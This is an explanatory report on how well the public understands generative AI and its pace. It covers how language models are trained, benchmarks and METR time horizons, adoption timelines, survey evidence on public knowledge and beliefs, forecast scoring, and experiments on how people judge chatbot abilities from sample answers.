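# How well the public and policymakers have understood generative AI and its timing

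## What is there to be right or wrong about?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Most of these are built on a large language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Since 2022, citizens, legislators, officials, commentators and professional forecasters have formed beliefs about what these systems could do, when they could do it and how fast people would adopt them. Many of those beliefs were specific enough to check against what happened.

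### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". During training, software feeds the model passages of real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that the right token would have had a higher probability. This procedure minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024, *The history of AI*).

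Developers call this first stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they also reward correct answers.

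That last technique helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from using more computing power when the model answers, and less from size alone. The same model can therefore perform better or worse depending on how much computation a user allows it, and two people who disagree about "what AI can do" may have tried different models or settings.

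A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and software that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next one. A user may catch a chatbot's mistake on the screen, but an agent's mistake can carry over into every later step. In the systems that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, a pop-up advertisement could derail a whole task.

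### Four things with four dates

People use "AI progress" to mean at least four different things. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. Deployment is the release of that capability in a product. Adoption is the use of that product by people and organisations, and economic effect is any resulting change in output, working time or wages. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a similar sequence in his lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, from methods to products to early adoption and adaptation, using AI coding as an example.

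AI coding tools took years to go from demonstration to widespread use. In July 2021, OpenAI published results for Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 with further training on code. Codex solved about 29% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. A few days earlier, GitHub had opened a limited preview of Copilot, a product that ran on Codex. It put Copilot on general sale in June 2022. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 44% of respondents said in 2023 that they used AI tools in their work, and 62% said so in 2024.

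The economic effect was still in dispute in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which programmers with AI assistance finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster. They also cite one in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, even though they believed it was making them more productive. Evidence of a much larger effect at a single company came in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that a heavily redacted study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. In 2022 it was right to say that AI could write working code and wrong to say that most programmers were already using it, but neither claim settles whether software had become cheaper to make.

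AI companies can also deliberately keep some of a model's capabilities from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply to use Mythos. Governments can restrict access too. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, an earlier version of Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under US export controls. Axios also reports that OpenAI first offered its model GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners. Someone who has used only a free chatbot can therefore understand it well but still be badly wrong about the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time.

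A forecast can also be right about the technology and wrong about its effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which argues more broadly that a long causal chain separates capability from social impact, points to a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay's predictions about the technology held up remarkably well, but its predictions about the social effects mostly did not.

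### How to measure it

The usual measure of capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. By early 2026 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level examination questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A fixed test makes scores from different years comparable, but they can overstate or understate ability. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, the score rises without any gain in ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, observes that designers often choose questions because current models fail them, which biases comparisons with people against the models.

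Test questions are also tidier than real work. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and practical usefulness the "evaluation gap", and mention a study in which an agent's code worked but still needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality. The gap had not closed by November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's own capability index.

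METR's time horizon is an attempt at a more intuitive scale. It expresses what a model can do as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

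p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's predicted chance of success, and b the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The choice of success rate makes a large difference. For the best systems that Bengio and colleagues covered, the 50% horizon was just over two hours and the 80% horizon only 25 minutes.

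A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works alone, since agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figures apply mainly to software work. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

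The scale is also not quite even. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The long upward trend still holds, but not every doubling is an equal step.

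METR has also had to keep extending its set of tasks. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026), and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Results were weaker on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

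Surveys and company records are the two measures of adoption. Survey results depend heavily on whether people are asked if they use AI "ever", "weekly" or "at work". Company records count active accounts, which do not correspond exactly to people. Both can miss use that nobody notices. As Axios points out, millions of people encounter AI in search summaries and customer-service bots without knowing it.

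### The record from 2020 to late 2026

ChatGPT began as an experimental release, according to The Jerusalem Post's fourth-anniversary article, *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever*. By September 2026, releases were so frequent that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all brought out models within 72 hours, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026). The table gives the main dates, with METR's 50% time horizon for some of the models. METR changed its task set over time, so the horizons allow only rough, order-of-magnitude comparisons.

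| Date | Event | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, running on GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | about 5 minutes |
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, its first reasoning model | – |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent | about 1 hour |
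| July 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems | – |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | – |
| November 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | – |

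At this rate, descriptions of AI soon become outdated, so a belief about it can be judged right or wrong only as of a particular date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. Nine months later, in testing before release, Anthropic's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

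### What makes a forecast checkable

"AI will soon transform programming" can never turn out false, because "soon" has no end date and "transform" has no agreed threshold. A checkable forecast needs a date, a threshold and a resolution source, meaning a publication or body whose figure decides whether the forecast was right. "By 31 December 2026, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for a public model" has all three. Even that forecast could have been hard to resolve, because for much of 2026 METR's tasks could not measure time horizons that long.

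Careful documents can also leave a threshold open. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, at the current rate of improvement, AI systems would by 2030 complete well-scoped software tasks that take human engineers multiple days, but they didn't specify a success rate. In their figures, the tasks that systems could complete 50% of the time were about five times as long as those they could complete 80% of the time. At the seven-month doubling time they cite, that gap would take well over a year to close. If the required success rate were 99%, nobody could tell whether the forecast had come true, because METR estimates that measuring at that level would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

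Forecasts usually come as a middle value and a range:

- Five forecasters expect an event in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2060. The median forecast is the middle one, 2030; the average is 2036, because a single late answer drags it upwards.
- One of them gives a 90% interval of 2027 to 2045, which means that she sees nine chances in ten of the event falling between those years.

Measurements also have ranges, usually called confidence intervals. METR's central figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR got that interval by repeating the calculation on random resamples of its tasks. Forecasts of three hours and eight hours were therefore both compatible with the evidence.

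Once the source has settled a question, anyone can score the forecast. A common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Under any such rule, a single forecast is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. Someone who gave 10% to an event that happened may not have been wrong, but if they gave 10% to each of a hundred events and forty happened, their probabilities were too low.

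## What does the public know about how chatbots work and what they can do?

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but far fewer can say how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research tested 2,301 US adults on both, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed their full public dataset.

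When asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents correctly chose writing and answering questions with text. The question was easy, since the alternatives were playing video games, controlling robots and managing spreadsheets. Only 39% said that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

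The next question was what an AI system is doing when it responds to someone. Only 28% chose the correct answer, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", while 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% believed it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% believed that a person in the background writes each answer. 51% chose the correct meaning of "hallucination", while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that the AI had been overwhelmed by too many questions.

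Frequent users did better than non-users on how AI learns, but not on the last two questions. Among frequent users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. On hallucination, 49% of frequent users and 52% of non-users were right, a difference too small to be meaningful in a survey of this size. Experience may not have helped on these questions because a chat window shows almost nothing about where an answer came from.

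### How wrong is the database answer?

The four answers to the question about responding add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option. That matters for the 28%, because people who know nothing and pick at random among four answers will be right a quarter of the time. If a share k of respondents know the answer and everyone else guesses, the share of right answers is

k + (1 − k)/4

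and a result of 28% gives k = 4%. This is too harsh a model, since random guessing would have spread the wrong answers evenly, and in fact more than seven times as many people chose the database as chose the person in the background. Lookup evidently strikes many people as the natural explanation. It also came up when researchers asked students to explain hallucination in their own words. One of the 52 who answered, in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned".

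Pollsters can get a very different picture by letting people admit that they don't know. Sidoti and Vogels (2023), in *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*, report a quiz that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, gave to 5,101 adults in May 2023. One question was how large language models such as ChatGPT come up with answers:

| Answer offered | Share choosing it |
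|---|---|
| Create a response from word patterns and relationships learned from internet text (scored as correct) | 32% |
| Search the internet and summarise the top results | 9% |
| Use a pre-written response and plug in keywords | 4% |
| Randomly generate sentences that reuse keywords from the question | 3% |
| Not sure | 53% |

About three in ten adults chose the expected answer in both the Pew quiz and the Searchlight survey two years later, in 2025, but the surveys are hard to compare beyond that. Among people who gave a definite answer, two-thirds were right in the Pew quiz and 28% in the Searchlight survey, but many Searchlight respondents would probably have said "not sure" if they could. The wording also differed. Pew's correct answer mentioned text "pulled from the internet", which may have attracted people who think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine. Searchlight's used the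 word "guessing", which may have put off people who find chatbots reliable. Results in the Pew quiz varied widely by education and age: 49% of college graduates were right, against 17% of people with a high-school education or less, and 45% of adults under 30 were right, against 15% of those aged 65 and over.

The technology has also changed since Pew asked its questions. In May 2023 the free version of ChatGPT had no access to the web, so Pew could fairly mark the search answer wrong. Many chatbots now search the web when someone asks about recent events. The software around the model sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input, along with the user's question. The model still writes its reply by predicting tokens, but the retrieved text influences each prediction.

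*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. Some information is in the model's weights, as a compressed and imperfect record of its training data. Some is in the current input, which includes the conversation so far. The rest is stored outside the model, in documents, user profiles and search indexes, and reaches the model only when the product fetches it. The people who chose "database" were describing that external store as if it were the whole system.

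The "looking up" part of the answer is now often partly right, but the "exact answer" part is still wrong, because even with a good source the model composes new text that may misstate it. Word prediction remains the better choice because it happens every time, whether or not the chatbot has searched. People who believe that chatbots look up answers in a database will expect the citations they produce to exist. That belief can lead to mistakes like the one in the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed citations that a chatbot had made up.

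The correct quiz answer, that chatbots predict the next word, can also mislead people. According to Lin, it accurately describes the mechanism but becomes a misconception when people treat it as a full account of what the system can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although all of them worked by predicting tokens. Someone who passes the quiz and concludes that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" may underestimate it more than someone who fails. Quizzes about how chatbots work are therefore weak evidence of how well people judge what chatbots can do.

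People often lack the words to describe how chatbots work. In *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, people interviewed in the US and India fell back on human terms such as "thinking" and "reading" to describe how chatbots handle information. Engineers use such terms too, and using them doesn't necessarily reflect a considered belief about whether machines have minds.

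### How many people have heard of chatbots?

In March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, 42% of US adults had heard nothing about it, 39% had heard a little and 18% had heard a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023), based on 10,701 respondents. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew's later figures, which show a decline in the share who had heard nothing. Over that period, Pew switched from asking about ChatGPT to asking about AI chatbots in general.

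| Pew survey | Heard nothing of ChatGPT | Heard nothing of AI chatbots | Heard nothing of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | – | 15% |
| March 2023 | 42% | – | – |
| July–August 2023 | 27% | – | 10% |
| February–March 2024 | 34% | – | – |
| August 2024 | – | 28% | 6% |
| February–March 2025 | 20% | – | – |
| June 2025 | – | – | 5% |
| February 2026 | – | 13% | 3% |

The rise from 27% to 34% can hardly mean that millions of people forgot about ChatGPT, so these figures also move for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The long-run direction is still clear. In February 2026, older and poorer people were more likely to have heard nothing about chatbots. Among adults aged 65 and over, 30% said they had heard nothing, compared with 5% of those under 30. The share was 20% among people on lower incomes and 4% among those on higher incomes.

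Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found almost no one who had never heard of AI chatbots, with between 0 and 3% of each age group saying so in August 2025. Civiqs offered "I have never heard of this" as a reply to a question about use, after naming five products, so a person with only a vague idea of chatbots could answer "no", whereas Pew asked directly how much people had heard. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) gives a lower bound on awareness across six countries, because 61% of respondents in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US said they had used a standalone generative AI system, up from 40% a year earlier.

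The public is more familiar with chatbots than with the agents that have developed from them. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents, although developers were already making some of their fastest progress on them.

### Do people know that chatbots make things up?

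People who misunderstand the term "hallucination" may still know that chatbots get things wrong. Someone who thinks it means "creating images in its mind", for example, has taken a metaphor literally. Mishra takes the 51% result on hallucination to mean that half the public does not know AI can make things up, but the wrong answers suggest a milder misunderstanding.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 40% agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong, and 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. Fifty-three percent said they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real.

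Statements containing "may" or "might" are easy to agree with, so the false statements in the same survey are a better test. About two-thirds of respondents (68%) rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and 9% accepted it. Fewer (51%) rejected the statement that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, while 18% agreed with it and the rest took neither side. About half (49%) rejected the claim that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way.

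*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, found similar awareness a few months earlier, in May 2025, when 70% of 1,503 US adults said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Majorities thought it at least sometimes gets facts wrong and makes up things that don't exist. A majority also thought it makes typos and grammatical errors, although writing fluent, correct English is what leading chatbots do most reliably. Some of the public's caution may therefore come from a general suspicion of machines, and only part of it from knowing how generative AI fails.

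Trust in generative AI's results was more strongly associated with finding it useful than with being familiar with it. After allowing for other factors, Kelley and colleagues found that the odds of trusting its results were 21 times as high among people who considered it very or extremely useful as among those who did not consider it useful. The odds were 2.3 times as high among people who called themselves very familiar with it as among those who were not familiar. The causation could run either way, and getting good answers could lead people both to trust the tool and to find it useful.

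None of these surveys measures whether people notice errors in AI output, which would take an experiment. About three-quarters of those who answered the question told Kelley and colleagues that they check AI output at least some of the time, but this is self-reported.

### Confidence and tested knowledge

People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for testing it. In the Kelley survey, 59% of adults called themselves somewhat or very familiar with generative AI. Three months later, 28% of the Searchlight sample chose word prediction as the way chatbots work. Because the samples were different, we can't tell how many people who called themselves familiar would also have chosen word prediction, but being familiar with generative AI is clearly not the same as being able to explain how it works.

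The most recent evidence suggests that using AI is one source of the gap. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 and reported, in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than it raises knowledge. This fits the Searchlight result for regular users. The survey is limited evidence, though, because the respondents were volunteers from online panels, and people who were already confident may use AI the most.

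A survey analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, compared tested knowledge with self-assessment more directly. People with high test scores tended to want heavy regulation. Frequent users, tech workers and self-declared experts had views closer to those of low scorers, and were more open to leaving developers a role in guiding development. This similarity in opinions does not show that the self-declared experts also scored badly, since a person can know a great deal about AI and still trust the companies that make it.

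People sometimes underrate their own understanding of AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2020 Australian study by Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba, which found that most people had an adequate working understanding of AI even when they described themselves as lacking knowledge. That was before today's kind of chatbot was in wide use, and ordinary use may since have made people more confident. Gottfried and colleagues found that 37% of chatbot users felt extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, although this confidence is about operating the tool and may well be justified.

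### What people think AI can do

Before the chatbot surveys, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence devised a true-or-false test of what AI can do and where people use it. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that 16% of 1,547 US adults passed by getting at least 12 of 20 questions right. Random guessing would have produced a pass rate of about 25%, so either many respondents had definite and mistaken beliefs, or many of them left questions unanswered.

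In the Wisconsin survey, Americans had a fairly modest view of what generative AI can do. Only 26% agreed that it can distinguish what is true from what is false, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. Both statements are too broad to be simply right or wrong, since models can outscore most people on science examinations and still invent a reference. The belief that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do" is more doubtful; 42% agreed with it and 33% disagreed. It is roughly true of a chatbot answering one question, but an agent chooses many steps that nobody has specified, even when a person has set the overall goal.

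Comparisons with specialists are most revealing when both groups answer the same questions. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, most of them in Europe. Of the public, 74% strongly believed that AI models cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The sample was far from representative. Participants were recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Still, recruitment alone is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

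Whether the public was wrong depends on what people mean by creativity. If it requires intention or lived experience, no test of a model's output can show whether the model is creative. If it means producing something new and valuable, the strong claim that AI can't be creative was already mistaken in 2025. Lin points to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a program scores them. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin also cites research that gives the sceptics some support, in which stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more like one another.

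For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In May 2024, they asked both groups which tasks an AI could do at human level without subjective experience, meaning without there being anything it is like to be that system. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks on the list.

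This disagreement affects forecasts. Someone who believes that a good novel requires an inner life, and that computers have none, will conclude that AI cannot write a good novel. That person may then ignore steady improvement in AI writing, because it does not address the obstacle they see. A researcher who sees no such requirement will extrapolate from the improvement. The two could agree on every fact about current models and still expect quite different things from the next one.

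The public and AI experts differ even more on the broadest questions about the future. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. These answers are also harder to score, because the 20 years end in 2044 and "positive" has no threshold. Experts are less uniformly optimistic than the 56% figure suggests, since around half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners thought AI's impact on society was or would be negative.

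In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% more slowly. By their own account, people who had underestimated the pace of AI outnumbered those who had overestimated it by about six to one. People remember their old forecasts poorly, and "pace" could refer to better models, more products or just more news. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the public had mostly fallen for exaggerated promises.

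### Do people think chatbots have experiences?

Surveys can show what people believe about whether AI systems have experiences and how far groups differ, but those beliefs can't be scored as right or wrong because there is no agreed answer. Dreksler and colleagues note that experts disagree about how to define subjective experience, how to detect it, and whether AI could have it. Lin states flatly that current language models are not conscious, and many specialists would agree, but no accepted test could prove it.

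The public and AI researchers differ little in their estimates of when AI will have subjective experience. In the Dreksler survey, the median member of the public gave a 5% probability that some AI system already had it in 2024, and the median researcher gave 1%. For 2034 the figures were 30% and 25%, and for 2100 they were 60% and 70%. Dreksler and colleagues also asked for the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and both medians were 2050. Respondents couldn't answer "never" to that question, which probably made the dates earlier. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about "never" separately, the public's median probability was 25% and the AI researchers' was 10%.

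Answers within each group varied enormously, which these medians don't show. The public's mean probability for 2024 was 16%, three times its median, because a minority gave very high numbers. About half of Loakman and Lin's respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI can think or be conscious, but some in both groups accepted it.

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming questioned 300 people in the US, and two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, frequent users more than others. Futurism reported this much-quoted result as a widespread and mistaken belief that ChatGPT is conscious. But it may be consistent with the findings above, because a person who puts the chance at 5%, like the median respondent in the Dreksler survey, could reasonably attribute "some degree" of consciousness to ChatGPT. The link with frequent use may reflect long conversations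 persuading people that the chatbot has a mind, or people who already suspect it has one enjoying the conversations more.

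## How do people judge a chatbot's abilities from the answers they see?

Most people learn what a chatbot can do by trying it. They see a few answers and guess from those how well it would answer other questions. In experiments, people make this guess much as they would about another person, which works well only where the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's.

### From one answer to the next question

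Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave the process a name, the human generalization function. Suppose a person starts out believing that a model f has a chance b(x | f) of answering question x correctly. They then see how f answered a different question, x′, and revise the chance to b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that turns the answer they saw into the revised belief, and the change in belief is

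Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Vafa and colleagues recruited people online and gave each 15 pairs of questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including all of MMLU. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get one question right, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then change their estimate. In a pilot, nobody changed their estimate for most of the randomly chosen pairs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to find pairs for which people probably would, and retrained it after each round of the survey. They collected 18,972 responses.

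Software could predict to some extent when people would revise their beliefs. Given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that ignored the questions' text. BERT's predictions suggest that people react more to failure than to success. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people would learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry from a correct answer to a basic question about colours, but a wrong answer would make them doubt that knowledge.

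These beliefs matter because people choose what to ask. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, but in everyday use the success rate is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

where h is the share of requests that consist of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user asks it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and asks it all three kinds of question. If they come up equally often, the second model is right two-thirds of the time and the first always, although the second can do everything that the first can and more.

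To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers combined eight models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would believe about each model. The table shows how well the two matched for four of the models. The columns show how sure a person would have to be before giving the model a question. Higher scores are better.

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
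| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca ranked first. The reversal is small and based on estimated beliefs, since nobody in the study gave a model any work. The scores themselves are more striking than the ranking. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have given the model about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly.

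Some failures would have surprised almost anyone. Respondents who saw Llama-2 answer an economics question about saving and spending became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. Llama-2 also tracked which positions players had swapped in a football match but failed a nearly identical puzzle.

### Treating what is hard for people as hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for such mistakes. In their model, people sum up a chatbot's skill in a field such as mathematics as a single hidden ability, θ, and give every task a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. For a higher ability θ′ and a greater difficulty δ′, the model also requires that

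p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

In this model, the more able solver's advantage is proportionally larger on harder tasks, so solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. A matching condition makes failing an easy problem stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Examiners grade school tests with models of this kind, which are a sensible way to judge people.

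The trouble comes from the difficulty that people put into the model. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the perceived difficulty of a task for AI is a mixture of its difficulty for humans, δ_H, and its true difficulty for AI, δ_A:

perceived difficulty = λ · δ_H + (1 − λ) · δ_A

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the habit of judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. This is also called performance anthropomorphism. The parameter λ measures how strongly a person does this, from 0 for someone who sees the true difficulty for AI to 1 for someone who assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for AI.

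Researchers tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about one in five at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

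The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But participants misjudged which problems ChatGPT would get wrong, putting its chance of success at around 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest.

Next, the researchers revealed how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked participants for a new estimate on another. Participants raised their estimates more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. For each 10 points of extra difficulty, estimates rose about 1.6 points more after a success and fell about 0.8 points less after a failure.

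Participants seem to have judged ChatGPT as they would a person who is good at mathematics, rather than an average person. When a separate group of 222 people estimated a randomly chosen human's chances of success, their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. But the most optimistic tenth of that group gave estimates very close to those for ChatGPT.

### What the mistake can cost

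A made-up example shows how a correct answer can lead someone astray. A user thinks that a new chatbot is equally likely to be a strong or a weak problem-solver. From her experience of people, she expects these success rates:

| | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 60% | 10% |
| Easy question | 98% | 70% |

Before she has seen any answers, her estimate for an easy question is the average of 98% and 70%, which is 84%, or odds of about 5 to 1. The chatbot then answers a hard question correctly. A strong solver does that six times as often as a weak one, so she now gives a 6/7 chance that the chatbot is strong. Her new estimate for an easy question is

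6/7 × 98% + 1/7 × 70% = 94%

or odds of about 16 to 1. She asks an easy question, and the chatbot gets it wrong.

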